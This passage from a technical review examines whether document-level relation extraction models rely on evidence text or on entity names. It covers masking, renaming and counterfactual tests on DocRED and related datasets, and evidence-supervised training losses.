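The percentages count only predictions that crossed the output threshold. If masking reduced the probability of "start time" from 0.95 to 0.60 and the threshold was 0.50, the prediction would count as unchanged, even though the evidence had contributed to it.

In their question-answering paper *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) deleted a sentence that annotators had marked as support for an answer and, separately, a control sentence of exactly the same length. In 63% to 78% of such pairs in their development data, the model gave its original answer after each deletion.

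They then compared the scores the model gave every word in its vocabulary as the start of the answer, before and after each deletion. Their measure is one minus the correlation between the two sets of scores, so it is 0 if the pattern is unchanged. Among pairs where the answer had stayed the same, deleting the supporting sentence changed the pattern more than the control did 82.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probability of the original answer barely distinguished the two deletions, falling further when the supporting sentence was deleted only 53.9% of the time.

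The supporting sentences therefore affected these models even when the answers did not change. Evidence words may likewise have influenced the relation models tested on DocRED-HWE, even though the results show that the models rarely needed those words. Lei and Liu similarly point out that human marks show that a sentence supports an answer, but not that the answer requires it.

Chen and colleagues did not include a control that masked four irrelevant words in each document. This would have shown how many predictions change after any edit of that size. If the control changed 15% of predictions, a model that changed 17% of its predictions when the evidence was removed would hardly be using the evidence.

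A control can also make a positive result convincing. *DocTrace* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about long documents and cites parts of their pages. Masking the cited parts changed 82.8% of its correct answers, while masking the same number of uncited parts changed 9.6%. Relation models seem to depend far less on evidence, but the tasks differ. Masking part of a page can hide the answer itself, while masking evidence words leaves both entity names in place, and the model only has to label the relation between them.

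### Negation in recent language models

The six relation models date from 2020 to 2022, but newer and much larger models also have trouble with "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

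This test differs from adding "not" to a document because the negation is in the question and any other city would be an acceptable answer. But the pattern of errors may be relevant to relation extraction. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues intervened on the internal values of four open models and found that negation works partly by suppressing the original answer, and that the suppression can be too weak when support for that answer is strong. Similarly, if a pair of familiar names strongly supports "start time", changing "starting" to "ending" may be too weak to overturn it.

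### Does a higher MAP mean greater sensitivity to evidence?

Chen and colleagues concluded that models with a higher MAP are more robust and generalise better. They based the robustness claim on how strongly the models responded to the masking and antonym tests. They reported that the models ranked in the same order on this measure as on MAP: ATLOP with BERT first, then ATLOP with RoBERTa, then DocuNet, with KD and SSAN roughly level in last place.

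The masking results fit that order, although ATLOP with RoBERTa and DocuNet are almost tied. KD is clearly less responsive than SSAN. In the antonym test, SSAN changed more of its predictions than DocuNet, which reverses their order, but the difference means little because it is only 0.25 percentage points, or about five predictions at most.

With so few models, the match could also be luck. A random ordering of the four that use RoBERTa would match their MAP order, in which the last two are tied, one time in twelve.

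The synonym test raises a more serious problem, because the models that changed more predictions in the masking test also changed more in this one, where a change is a mistake. ATLOP with BERT, which has the highest MAP, changed 6.5% of its predictions when a word was replaced by its synonym, compared with 1.3% for KD. Models with a higher MAP were more sensitive to edits of the evidence words, whether or not the edit was meant to change the relation.

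The next table lists the models by MAP. The first column of figures is the share of predictions that changed under antonyms minus the share that changed under synonyms. This difference measures whether a model responds to meaning, but only roughly, because the two tests cover different sets of relations. The last two columns are relation F1 on DocRED's validation set and on the 96 documents that experts labelled from scratch.

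| Model | Antonym minus synonym | F1, validation | F1, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLOP (BERT) | 3.1 | 61.1 | 40.6 |
| ATLOP (RoBERTa) | 5.6 | 63.2 | 42.1 |
| DocuNet | 5.7 | 63.9 | 42.8 |
| KD | 3.3 | 67.1 | 45.8 |
| SSAN | 7.0 | 62.1 | 48.7 |

The model with the highest MAP distinguished least between antonyms and synonyms, while SSAN, which had one of the lowest MAPs, distinguished most. ATLOP with BERT has the lowest validation F1 and may also have more predictions close to the threshold. Any edit can push such predictions across it, and this alone could make the model look sensitive to evidence. Masking random words would help to show whether the model is sensitive to the evidence or to any edit.

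The evidence for the claim about generalisation is weaker. Chen and colleagues tested it on the 96 relabelled documents, because the labels on those documents differ so much from the training data. There, the models with the highest MAP had the lowest F1.

The MAP order itself may not reflect what the models use, either. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had a second language model rewrite the words that an attribution method ranked highest, and measured how much of a text it had to rewrite to change a classifier's answer. For the fine-tuned model on film review sentences, it had to rewrite about 45% of the tokens when integrated gradients ranked them, the same as when they were chosen at random, and about 34% when they were ranked by the size of the plain gradient. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed integrated gradients from a reference of zeros, as Chen and colleagues did, but with only five steps,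 which may be too few for accurate scores.

### Removing sentences that are not evidence

A model that relies on the evidence should also be unaffected when irrelevant text disappears. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Document-Level Relation Extraction with Sentences Importance Estimation and Focusing*, found that this often fails. Their example is an article on the band Rage Against the Machine:

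1. The band is from Los Angeles.
2. Its members include the drummer Brad Wilk.
3. It signed with Epic Records and released a debut album, also called *Rage Against the Machine*.

Sentences 1 and 2 are the evidence that Wilk is a member of the band. GAIN, a model that builds a graph of the entities in a document, found the relation when given all three sentences, but not when given only the first two. Sentence 3 does not mention Wilk, but it repeats the band's name as an album title, and removing that repetition may have caused the failure.

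To find out which sentences matter to a model, Xu and colleagues remove them one at a time. If $P$ is the probability of a relation given the whole document and $P_{-n}$ is its probability without sentence $n$, the sentence's importance is

$$g_n = P \ln \frac{P}{P_{-n}}$$

A sentence whose removal reduces the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 has an importance of 0.99. The importance is 0 if the probability does not change and negative if it rises. Sentences that score below 0.8 count as non-evidence.

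Training then penalises the model if removing such a sentence changes its prediction. At each step, the procedure removes one random sentence from the document. For every entity pair and relation for which that sentence counts as non-evidence, it adds the loss

$$L_{\text{focus}} = -\left[P \ln P_{-n} + (1-P)\ln(1-P_{-n})\right]$$

For $P = 0.9$, the loss is 0.33 if the probability stays at 0.9 without the sentence and 0.69 if it falls to 0.5. The total training loss is the average of this loss and the ordinary relation loss. The method does not require people to mark evidence.

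Xu and colleagues tested the new training on three models that use simple word vectors instead of BERT. The table gives the models' scores on DocRED's development set before and after this training. For relations known to be correct, the evidence scores measure how well the sentences with the highest importance match those that annotators marked.

| Model | Relation F1 | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Evidence F1 |
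|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 50.9 → 54.2 | 60.1 → 65.0 | 68.4 → 68.0 | 64.0 → 66.5 |
| HeterGSAN | 54.4 → 56.3 | 65.4 → 71.4 | 71.0 → 70.2 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| GAIN | 55.3 → 57.0 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 71.2 → 71.6 | 68.1 → 71.8 |

With BERT, relation F1 on the test set rose by between 1.1 and 2.7 points.

Almost all the improvement in evidence F1 came from precision. Fewer irrelevant sentences affected the predictions, but the share of human evidence sentences that affected them hardly changed. The split between precision and recall depends partly on the cut-off, which Xu and colleagues chose separately to give the best F1, but this pattern is what one would expect from a loss that only penalises sensitivity.

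The method could make a model less sensitive to evidence, because it uses the model's own behavior to decide what counts as evidence. If a model relies on the names "Riddarhuset" and "Sweden", removing the sentence that makes Stockholm the capital of Sweden may barely change its prediction. The sentence then counts as non-evidence, and training reinforces the model's insensitivity to it. The threshold also requires a large drop in probability. When $P$ is 0.9, a sentence counts as evidence only if removing it brings the probability below 0.37. The steady recall suggests this did little harm overall, but the results do not rule out harm for relations that the model predicts from names.

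Xu and colleagues obtained 74% to 87% of the gain in relation F1 without the importance score, by treating every sentence that had no entity mentions as non-evidence. Treating a random half of the sentences as non-evidence also helped, but less. Part of the benefit therefore comes from training on more varied versions of each document.

Xu and colleagues' evidence for robustness consists of scatter plots and the article on the band. The plots compare each probability with and without a random non-evidence sentence, and the points lie closer to the diagonal after the new training. Xu and colleagues do not report how often a prediction changed, so their results cannot be compared with the percentages for masking.

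### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

Welbl and colleagues call a model oversensitive if its answer changes when the meaning of the input does not, and undersensitive if its answer stays the same when the meaning changes. In one example of undersensitivity, a BERT model was asked what Fort Caroline was renamed after a Spanish attack, and it gave the correct answer with a probability of 98%. When asked instead what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed, it gave the same answer with a probability of 99%.

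One model can have both faults, because relying on the wrong cues can cause both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relation model adds up points for each cue in the article on Rage Against the Machine and outputs "member of" if the total exceeds 2.4. The names of the drummer and the band contribute 2.0, the statement about the band's members 0.1, and the repeated name in sentence 3 0.5, for a total of 2.6. Masking the statement leaves 2.5, so the model still outputs the relation without its evidence. Removing sentence 3 instead leaves 2.1, so the model drops the relation even though its evidence is intact.

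In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found both faults in image classifiers. They could replace almost everything people would recognise in a picture without changing the probabilities a classifier gave to 1,000 categories. They attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, which rewards a model for predicting the label but not for using everything in the input that is relevant to the label. By the same reasoning, if names already predict most of DocRED's labels, a relation model gains little from learning what "starting at" means.

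No single experiment here fully measures both faults in the same relation model. The masking test did not include GAIN, and Xu and colleagues removed whole sentences rather than words. The closest result is for ATLOP with BERT, which kept 79% of its predictions when the evidence words were hidden but changed 6.5% of its predictions when a synonym replaced one of those words.

The two faults also call for different training. A loss like Xu and colleagues' trains a model to keep its prediction when irrelevant text is removed. It doesn't require the prediction to weaken when the evidence is removed, so a model that used only the two names could satisfy it perfectly.

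## Deciding from names instead of text

When Chen and colleagues masked the evidence words but left both entity names in the document, the six relation models kept at least 79% of their predictions. The names alone may have been enough to make those predictions. Researchers have tested this by giving models only the names, and by changing the names in the text.

### What models predict from two names

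Chen and colleagues reduced documents to the template "A X B", where A and B are the two entities and X is one or more words. With X left empty, the input for the orchestra article would be just "Riddarhuset Sweden". Models given only the names reached an F1 of 53% on DocRED's validation set, about 85% of their score on full documents.

Chen and colleagues then filled X with the words that integrated gradients had ranked highest for the relation. The score fell, though it should have risen if the models relied on these words. This is further reason to doubt that the attributions identify what the models use. The top-ranked words were often names and full stops, which add little to a template that already contains both names. But a string like "Riddarhuset . , Sweden" is also unlike the training text, so any filler might have lowered the score. A comparison with random words would show whether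 the attributed words were any better.

The 53% shows that DocRED contains a strong shortcut, but not that a model uses it when given the whole document.

In *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a RoBERTa model called IRE on TACRED, a dataset of single sentences. They compared its predictions on the full sentences with its predictions when they masked everything except the two names. For three common relations, such as "employee of", the two predictions matched more than half the time.

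They also built a harder test set from the sentences for which the names alone gave the wrong answer. A model that always followed the names would score 0 on it. IRE scored an F1 of 56.4, compared with 63.1 on the full test set, so the rest of the sentence often outweighed the names. In some of these sentences the names may have suggested no relation, which is probably easier to outweigh than a wrong relation.

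### Revealing the text a little at a time

People can also guess relations from names, and ordinary evidence marking conceals it. Klöser, Büsgen and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Relation Classification Models with Semantic Extents*, used a procedure that exposes such guesses. They worked with ACE 05, a dataset of relations within single sentences, mostly from news. Two annotators first saw only the arguments, which are the two phrases whose relation is in question. If they were unsure of the relation, they could ask for more words, which appeared in this order:

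1. words grammatically attached to either argument;
2. verbs on the grammatical path between the arguments;
3. the other words between the arguments;
4. the rest of the sentence.

Klöser and colleagues use the term "semantic extent" for the text revealed by the time of the decision. One of their examples is "He had previously worked at NBC Entertainment". The words "He", "at" and "NBC Entertainment" could belong to a sentence about a visit, but adding "worked" rules that out.

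The annotators labelled 220 sentences and could rarely decide from the arguments alone. For possessives and similar phrases, they usually needed only the words attached to an argument. When a verb expressed the relation, they often needed more of the sentence. Their F1 scores were 0.85 and 0.78, but they had some help because they chose from the three labels that a model ranked most likely.

Klöser and colleagues then revealed words to a RoBERTa model in the same order, until it made the same prediction as it had on the full sentence, with a high enough probability. The arguments alone were often enough. The model's F1 was 0.86 on those sentences and 0.77 on the others, so deciding early did not hurt its score on this dataset.

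The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the model and people. The annotators could decline to answer until they were sure, but the model had to choose a label at every step. In addition, some arguments in ACE 05 are ordinary nouns rather than names. In "the wife of one of my friends", the argument "wife" suggests a family relation, so a model that relies on it is using part of the text that states the relation.

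A second experiment tested whether the model ignored the context when given the whole sentence. Klöser and colleagues used ChatGPT to write new sentences that kept the arguments but changed the relation, along the lines of "his wife and one of my friends are coworkers". The model changed its prediction in 41% of cases when the arguments alone had been enough for the original prediction, and in 84% when it had needed more words. The result for partial input therefore helped predict which sentences the model would misread, but the model did not always ignore the context when the arguments had been enough. Each percentage comes from 120 sentences built around only 12 pairs of arguments, so both are imprecise.

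### Crude name swaps

Chen and colleagues also changed the names in full documents by masking every name, shuffling the names within each document, or replacing them with names that never occur in the training data. The table gives relation F1.

| Model | Original | Masked | Shuffled | Unseen names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLOP (BERT) | 61.1 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 6.1 |
| ATLOP (RoBERTa) | 63.2 | 27.3 | 17.5 | 7.4 |
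| DocuNet | 63.9 | 8.6 | 18.6 | 8.1 |
| SSAN | 62.1 | 35.4 | 22.7 | 6.1 |
| EIDER | 64.3 | 35.5 | 23.0 | 8.5 |
| KD | 67.1 | 29.7 | 20.4 | 7.6 |

These scores understate how much four of the six models can extract without familiar names. Those four did far better with no names at all than with unseen ones, so the unseen names must have interfered in some way besides removing a clue.

In *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024) suggest that this is because such swaps draw on a very limited source of names and can change an entity's type, so that some labels no longer hold. If a person's name replaces a city's name, the document no longer gives anyone's place of birth. Masking causes a different problem. With every name hidden, a reader of the orchestra article could not tell that sentences 1 and 4 mention the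 same city, so they could not work out which country Riddarhuset is in.

Much of what a name contributes is the entity's type, which people need to know too. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, found that hiding the names in TACRED lowered IRE's F1 from 74.6 to 22.0. When the placeholder gave the type, such as "person", F1 was 60.9.

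### Renaming that keeps the type

Meng and colleagues designed a procedure that changes the names but preserves the types:

1. Link each entity to its entry in Wikidata. One of their examples is the band Westlife.
2. Look up its specific type, in this case "boy band".
3. Find other entries of the same type that have at least as many alternative names.
4. Choose one at random and replace each name of the old entity with a different name of the new one. For example, "Sony Music" becomes "Matador Records" and "Sony" becomes "Matador".

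Meng and colleagues made five versions of each evaluation document in DocRED and Re-DocRED and called the results Env-DocRED and Env-Re-DocRED. They changed the names of more than 92% of the entities and used a set of rules to produce new numbers and dates.

They tested three relation models, each with two encoders. F1 fell by 21% to 31% of its original value. The best model's score fell from 79.3 on Re-DocRED to 57.0 on the renamed documents. These losses are serious but much smaller than those caused by the crude swaps. DocuNet with a RoBERTa encoder fell from 63.9 to 8.1 when Chen and colleagues inserted unseen names, but only from 63.8 to 48.4 on Env-DocRED. Most of the larger drop therefore probably came from how the names were chosen rather than from their unfamiliarity.

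The models mainly missed relations and added few false ones. With a BERT encoder, the precision of NCRL, a variant of ATLOP, fell only from 84.6% to 81.5% on Re-DocRED, but its recall fell from 65.5% to 37.3%, which implies it output about 41% fewer relations. The text apparently still supported many of the relations it no longer output, but without familiar names their scores did not pass the threshold.

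Relations between entities that never share a sentence suffered about twice as much:

| NCRL (BERT) | Re-DocRED | Env-Re-DocRED | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities share a sentence | 76.4 | 59.9 | 22% |
| Entities never share a sentence | 71.6 | 42.5 | 41% |

This matters because such relations are the reason for working with whole documents. If the model had combined statements from different sentences, consistent renaming should have done little harm, since the new names connect the sentences just as the old ones did. The model may have relied on familiar names instead. Renaming also made documents with many entities harder. Each additional entity lowered NCRL's F1 by about 0.24 points on Re-DocRED and 0.69 points on the renamed documents.

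A model could take the shortcut of outputting the relation "country" for any building and any country. Replacing both names with others of the same type would not reveal this, because the model's answer would stay the same. In this respect, the results understate how much the models rely on names.

In another respect, tests that replace names overstate how much models rely on them. The procedure chooses each name separately, so a renamed orchestra article might describe Lyon as the capital of Peru. A model with some knowledge of geography then has a new reason to reject the relation. Labels that depended on background knowledge, like the one that places Iași in Moldavia, also lose their support, because nobody would know an equivalent fact about two randomly chosen names.

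Wang and colleagues (2023) report larger drops on single sentences. F1 on TACRED fell by 30% to 50% when they replaced people and organisations with random others from Wikipedia. If a model still gave the right answer, they drew new names and tried again, up to 200 times. If each new set of names had only a 1% chance of causing an error, independently of the others, 87% of the sentences would produce one within 200 attempts. The test therefore measures how easily an attacker can find names that mislead a model, while the figures from Meng and colleagues are closer to the effect of an ordinary change of names.

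### Counterfactual documents

F1 on renamed documents does not show whether a model loses relations it found in the originals. Modarressi, Köksal and Schütze (2024) measured this directly in *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals*. They took the relations a model had extracted correctly from a Re-DocRED document and counted how many it also extracted from a counterfactual version, which describes things that are not true.

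The new names came from other documents in the dataset. A replacement had to have the same broad type as the original, take part in similar relations and occur in similar contexts. This prevents sentences like "Obama was born in Panthera leo", where the name of a species replaces the name of a place. Documents were kept only if the replacements affected at least 70% of their relations.

One example replaces the names in an article about *The Eminem Show*, so that the album becomes *London Calling* by Marilyn Manson. The model correctly extracted from the original article that the single "Cleanin' Out My Closet" is part of the album. When the single was renamed "The Ultimate Collection", the model failed to extract the same relation, although the wording around the names was unchanged.

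Across the test set, a model trained on ordinary documents repeated 68.6% of its correct extractions on the counterfactual versions. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that more than 30% of its correct output depended on particular entities or on knowledge of the facts. That is probably too high, because some of the counterfactual labels are wrong. The researchers checked 50 of the new relations by hand and judged that the changed document supported 45. If that 90% holds throughout, a model that read every document correctly would score about 90%, and names would account for nearer 20 points of the shortfall than 30. Models trained on counterfactual documents scored between 88% and 90%, which fits this estimate. With a sample of only 50, though, the true share of valid labels could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

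### The same tests on language models

Large language models prompted with a few examples have the same weakness. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo three example documents and measured an F1 of 32.4 on Re-DocRED and 23.1 on the renamed version. That is a relative fall of 29%, about the same as for the fine-tuned encoders. GPT-3.5 Turbo's F1 fell from 16.0 to 13.0. Both models are now old, and neither was good at the task even with the original names.

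Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) found smaller effects in a newer experiment, reported in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*. They tested five open models with up to about 8 billion parameters on 5,457 single sentences. Each question offered a relation, its inverse and an unrelated relation, for example "child", "father" and "followed by". They asked the questions with the original names, with invented names, and with "XXX" and "YYY" in place of the names.

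| Dataset | Original names | Invented names | XXX and YYY |
|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | 42.5 | 39.6 | 37.7 |
| TekGen | 55.2 | 55.0 | 52.8 |

The figures are average F1 scores for questions that did not define the relations. The drops on FewRel are statistically significant, but those on TekGen are not. Efeoglu and Paschke warn against treating the differences as direct evidence of memorisation, because their software left some names unchanged and may have made some sentences unnatural. In their example, "Niels Bohr and his son Aage" became "Devin Rodriguez and his son Aage".

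The low scores may also be due more to ambiguous questions than to poor reading. The answer key gives "child" for the relation "from Aage to Niels Bohr", but "father" would be correct under the definitions that the researchers supplied in another version of the question. A model that is unsure which direction the question means will score badly whatever the names are.

This task is also easier to solve from the text than document-level extraction, since the statement is usually in one short sentence. The effect of changing names varies between tasks. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) compared five models on a range of benchmarks. Anonymising the names greatly reduced performance on one benchmark with many names and long texts, but hardly affected it on another with similar numbers of names. The number of names in a text did not predict the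 size of the fall.

Other studies make the text contradict a fact that a model may know. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models often relied entirely on stored knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 language models on six relations. For the official languages of countries, the models gave the memorised answer 58% of the time on average, and larger models tended to do so more often. Small models almost never did so for book authorship, but some of them did not know who wrote the books. A model that follows the text may have no competing memory, so following the text on obscure names is weak evidence that it will do so on famous ones.

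None of the name experiments on relation extraction fully separates the effect of losing a familiar name from the effect of losing information. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a study of fact-checking, used a control that could help. It compared a language model's verdicts on claims before and after masking the names, then did the same with a model that had nothing to recall about the claims. Any change in the second model's verdicts must come from the masking itself. Accuracy did not capture much of the effect, changing by only 0.032, because the effects of recall on the verdicts for true and false claims nearly cancelled out.

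### Where the shortcut comes from

Following earlier work, Meng and colleagues distinguish two ways a name can help a model. The encoder may have learned facts about the entity during pretraining, such as that Westlife is a boy band. It may also have learned during fine-tuning that the name tends to occur with a certain label, such as "performer". Renaming entities reduces both kinds of help. In Re-DocRED's test set, the median entity takes part in 81 relations in Wikidata before renaming and 13 after. The share of entity mentions that also occur in the training set falls from 27% to 7%. Because both fall together, the experiment cannot show which matters more.

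*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) provides independent evidence for the role of pretraining. It compared ordinary language models with ones trained on text where placeholders replaced the names. With placeholders, accuracy on questions without any supporting text fell from 34.1% to 2.9%, while accuracy on another set of factual questions rose from 43.1% to 48.1%. Neither effect was as large when random words were masked at the same rate. Pretraining on real names evidently teaches a model facts, and it may also make the model worse at using a text.

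The third possible cause is DocRED's labels. Because most of them began as recommendations from Wikidata, a relation may be labeled when the names are famous but not when similar wording connects obscure ones. Fame would then be a useful clue for a model trained on this data. Models can learn to reproduce the gaps in the labels. In *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, reinforcement learning on DocRED raised a model's F1 by 0.025 under DocRED's labels but not under Re-DocRED's. About 20% of the predictions that the model had learned to drop were true relations that DocRED's annotators had missed.

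Renaming entities lowered scores slightly more for models trained on Re-DocRED, which adds labels missing from DocRED, than for models trained on DocRED. The score of NCRL with RoBERTa fell by 22% on DocRED and by 28% on Re-DocRED, and the other five models show the same pattern. If missing labels were the main reason models rely on names, the drop should have been smaller on Re-DocRED. The comparison is imperfect because models trained on the older labels proposed many of the added ones and may have favoured familiar names, but it suggests that completing the labels does not stop models from relying on names.

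Chen and colleagues propose another explanation, called collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes. Suppose a college admits only people who are good at sport or mathematics. Students there who are bad at sport must be good at mathematics, so the two abilities are correlated among students even if they are unrelated in the wider population.

In Chen and colleagues' diagram, frequent names and the words that state a relation both influence whether a text enters the corpus. Those words also determine the relation. Chen and colleagues infer that selecting texts this way makes names and stated relations correlated, so a model given only the selected texts learns to predict relations from names. They make the same argument about full stops and function words.

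They call this a proof, but the diagram does not settle the direction of the correlation, or even guarantee one. Suppose that half of all texts contain a famous name and half state the relation, independently of each other. The result depends on how texts enter the corpus:

| How texts enter the corpus | Relation stated, famous name | Relation stated, no famous name |
|---|---|---|
| Every text with at least one of the two features | 50% | 100% |
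| Each feature doubles a text's chance | 67% | 67% |
| 90% of texts with both features, 10% of others | 90% | 50% |

Familiar names made the models in the renaming experiments more likely to output a relation. Only the last rule produces a correlation in that direction. Chen and colleagues give no evidence that Wikipedia or DocRED follows that rule.

"Stockholm" and "Sweden" often occur together in text because Stockholm is in Sweden, and the text often states the relation for the same reason. This is a simpler explanation than selection, since a model could predict relations from names even with a perfectly representative sample of true documents. The selection argument is even weaker for full stops, because they occur in nearly every document and their presence therefore cannot distinguish one relation from another.

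An experiment could separate the explanations by changing which texts are in the training data without changing the names in them. Training on placeholders does not separate them, because it removes the correlation between names and facts whatever its origin.

### True in the world but not stated in the text

In the masking test, a model that still gave 1 September 1939 as the start of World War II had the date right, but whether its answer was a mistake depends on what relation extraction is for.

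By the task's definition, a model that still predicts the relation from the masked document is wrong, because that document no longer supports it. Other work on knowledge graphs applies a similar standard. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) counts an extracted property as faithful only if the passage cited for it supports it. *GraphMERT* (2025) separates factual errors from content that the source does not support, so a true statement can still count as a hallucination.

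Deciding from names is a problem even for someone who only wants a larger collection of true facts. A model that supplies facts from memory mostly supplies famous ones, which databases like Wikidata already contain. People extract relations from documents to find the facts those databases lack, and remembering famous names doesn't help with that.

Predictions based on names can also be false. Wang and colleagues (2022) give two examples in which IRE output a relation that the sentence does not state. One sentence mentions the company ShopperTrak and foot traffic in the U.S., and the model predicted that the company had its headquarters there. This happens to be correct, since ShopperTrak was based in Chicago. The other sentence reports that a woman named Bibi refused demands that she convert to Islam, and the model wrongly gave Islam as her religion. In both cases the model gave the same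 answer when given only the names. A user who accepts the first prediction because it is true can't tell that the second came from the same kind of guess.

The antonym test is harder to judge, because a sensible reader who sees that World War II "ended" on 1 September 1939 may suspect a misprint and keep the correct date in mind. A model that does the same is not obviously misreading the document, although it should not cite that sentence as support. Relying on remembered facts does harm when the text is right and the memory is out of date, for example when a news report names a company's new chief executive.

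When a test uses well-known names, a model may miss a clearly stated relation because it cannot extract the relation from the text or because it favors conflicting facts learned in training. Invented names rule out the second explanation, because the model has learned no facts about invented people.

The text does not support some of DocRED's labels, so a model can raise its F1 score by supplying those labels from memory, which the masking test counts as a failure. Such labels are too rare to explain why the models kept so many predictions after the evidence was removed.

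## Training models to use human evidence

If a model relies on names because they predict the labels, different training might teach it to use the text. Chen and colleagues recommended training on human evidence, which they thought could be essential to making relation models robust. Such training usually makes a model's evidence resemble people's, but it less consistently changes what the model uses or how well it handles new kinds of text.

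### Two losses for a small number of marks

Tang and colleagues tested the idea on a simplified version of DocRED. Their RoBERTa model receives the names of two entities followed by the document, and picks one of 96 relations or "no relation". The correct answer is "no relation" for a third of the examples. The team supplied evidence sentences for only a tenth of the training examples, because few real projects could afford to annotate more.

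To extract the model's evidence, they ranked sentences with the attribution method DeepLIFT and kept the fewest top-ranked sentences that reproduced the prediction. If the model gives "country" a probability of 0.90 for Riddarhuset and Sweden from the full article about the orchestra, the selected sentences must lead it to the same relation with a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72. When the top sentence gives 0.60 and the top two together give 0.85, the procedure stops at two, although a single lower-ranked sentence might also have been enough.

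They then added two losses to the training. The attention loss uses the weights $\alpha_i$ that the last layer assigns to each token $i$ when it updates the marker at the start of the input, whose vector the classifier uses. If $E$ is the set of tokens in the marked sentences, the loss is

$$L_{\text{attention}} = -\ln \sum_{i \in E} \alpha_i$$

The loss is 1.61 if the marked sentences receive 20% of the attention and 0.22 if they receive 80%. DREEAM's loss is lowest when every marked sentence receives an equal share, but this loss depends only on their total. A model could therefore minimize it by attending only to a single name or full stop in one marked sentence.

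The entropy loss uses a copy $D'$ of the document without the marked sentences. Training pushes the model to be as uncertain as possible about this copy, by maximising

$$H = -\sum_y P(y \mid D') \ln P(y \mid D')$$

where $y$ runs over the 97 possible labels. $H$ is 0 if the model is certain of one label and about 4.57 if it considers all of them equally likely. The two names stay in the input, because they come before the document, so this loss directly discourages the model from deciding on names alone.

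However, a model could satisfy it more easily by learning to be uncertain whenever a name is missing from the text. The orchestra article, for example, never mentions Riddarhuset once its fourth sentence is removed. Training on further copies that lack only irrelevant sentences and keep the usual labels would not prevent this, because those copies still contain the names. Deleting only the words that state the relation would prevent it.

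### Results on Wikipedia articles and brain scan reports

The table shows how each loss affected the model's accuracy and its agreement with human evidence. The last two columns are for mass effect, the sign of displaced brain tissue described earlier.

| Training | Accuracy, DocRED | Evidence F1, DocRED | Accuracy, mass effect | Evidence precision, mass effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.0 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 16.5 |
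| Attention loss | 83.2 | 70.3 | 69.2 | 65.6 |
| Entropy loss | 81.8 | 69.9 | 45.3 | 15.8 |
| Both losses | 82.7 | 73.1 | 76.7 | 77.8 |

On DocRED, the two losses together raised evidence F1 by about six points and hardly changed accuracy. The model selected an average of 1.65 sentences, about as many as people did (1.59).

A rule that selects every sentence naming either entity, regardless of what the sentence asserts, has an evidence F1 of 61.5. Even the model trained with both losses scores less than 12 points higher. Tang and colleagues also trained a separate model on the two names alone, which had an accuracy of 66.4%. Always answering "no relation" would give an accuracy of about 33%, so the names alone account for about two thirds of the improvement from there to 83.0%.

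Evidence F1 probably understates how acceptable the selected sentences are. When Tang and colleagues read a random sample of errors, they found that in about 60% of them the relation was arguably correct or the selected sentences were related to the marked ones. In one example, the architect Anton Erhard Martinelli was born and died in Vienna. The model predicted "place of birth" and selected the sentence about his birth, but the label was "place of death". In about a quarter of the errors, the model needed too many sentences to reach high enough confidence. It selected one more sentence on average when it predicted the wrong relation, so a long list of evidence could be a warning to someone checking the output.

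The improvement on brain scan reports was much larger, partly because the starting point was so low. About 16.5% of the sentences in a report are evidence for mass effect, so randomly chosen sentences would have matched the original model's precision. The model had only 327 training reports, and radiologists had labeled them from the images, so a label could describe something that the report did not mention.

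Tang and colleagues trained this model on evidence marked by a program that searches for keywords and negations, rather than by people. They then compared the model's choices with sentences highlighted by four radiology residents. The program had an evidence precision of 84.8%, but its F1 on the labels was only 11.8, compared with 60.0 for the model trained with both losses. The model apparently learned from the keyword matches how to find evidence, without being limited to those keywords. In one report, it gave high attribution scores to "downward displacement of the brain stem", which implies mass effect without using the term.

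On its own, the entropy loss lowered accuracy on mass effect to 45.3% and F1 to zero. It helped when combined with the attention loss, but the evaluation covered only 68 reports, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Is sufficient evidence faithful?

Tang and colleagues describe their evidence as "faithful by our definition", because the model makes the same prediction from the selected sentences as from the full document. They add that the selections are short and come from an attribution method, which makes it more likely that the model used them. This is better than highlighting sentences for a user without any check. But the definition covers only sufficiency, and the test for it is easy to pass.

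As with other sufficiency tests, the names alone may reproduce the prediction. The model receives both names whichever sentences the procedure selects, so if the names are enough, the procedure will stop after one sentence. An average of 1.42 sentences for the model trained only on labels could mean that most relations depend on a single sentence, or that the model relied heavily on the names.

Other results in the same experiment suggest that sufficiency is not very demanding. Given only the first two sentences of each article, the model still reached 75.3% accuracy. Some of that accuracy is legitimate, because opening sentences often contain real evidence. A fair control would count how often random sentences pass the 0.8 test. The procedure also doesn't test whether the prediction weakens when the selected sentences are removed. The entropy loss trains the model to respond to their removal,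 but Tang and colleagues do not report whether the model does so on new documents. They acknowledge that attribution methods are approximate and that the extracted evidence does not prove a prediction reliable.

### Training on renamed documents

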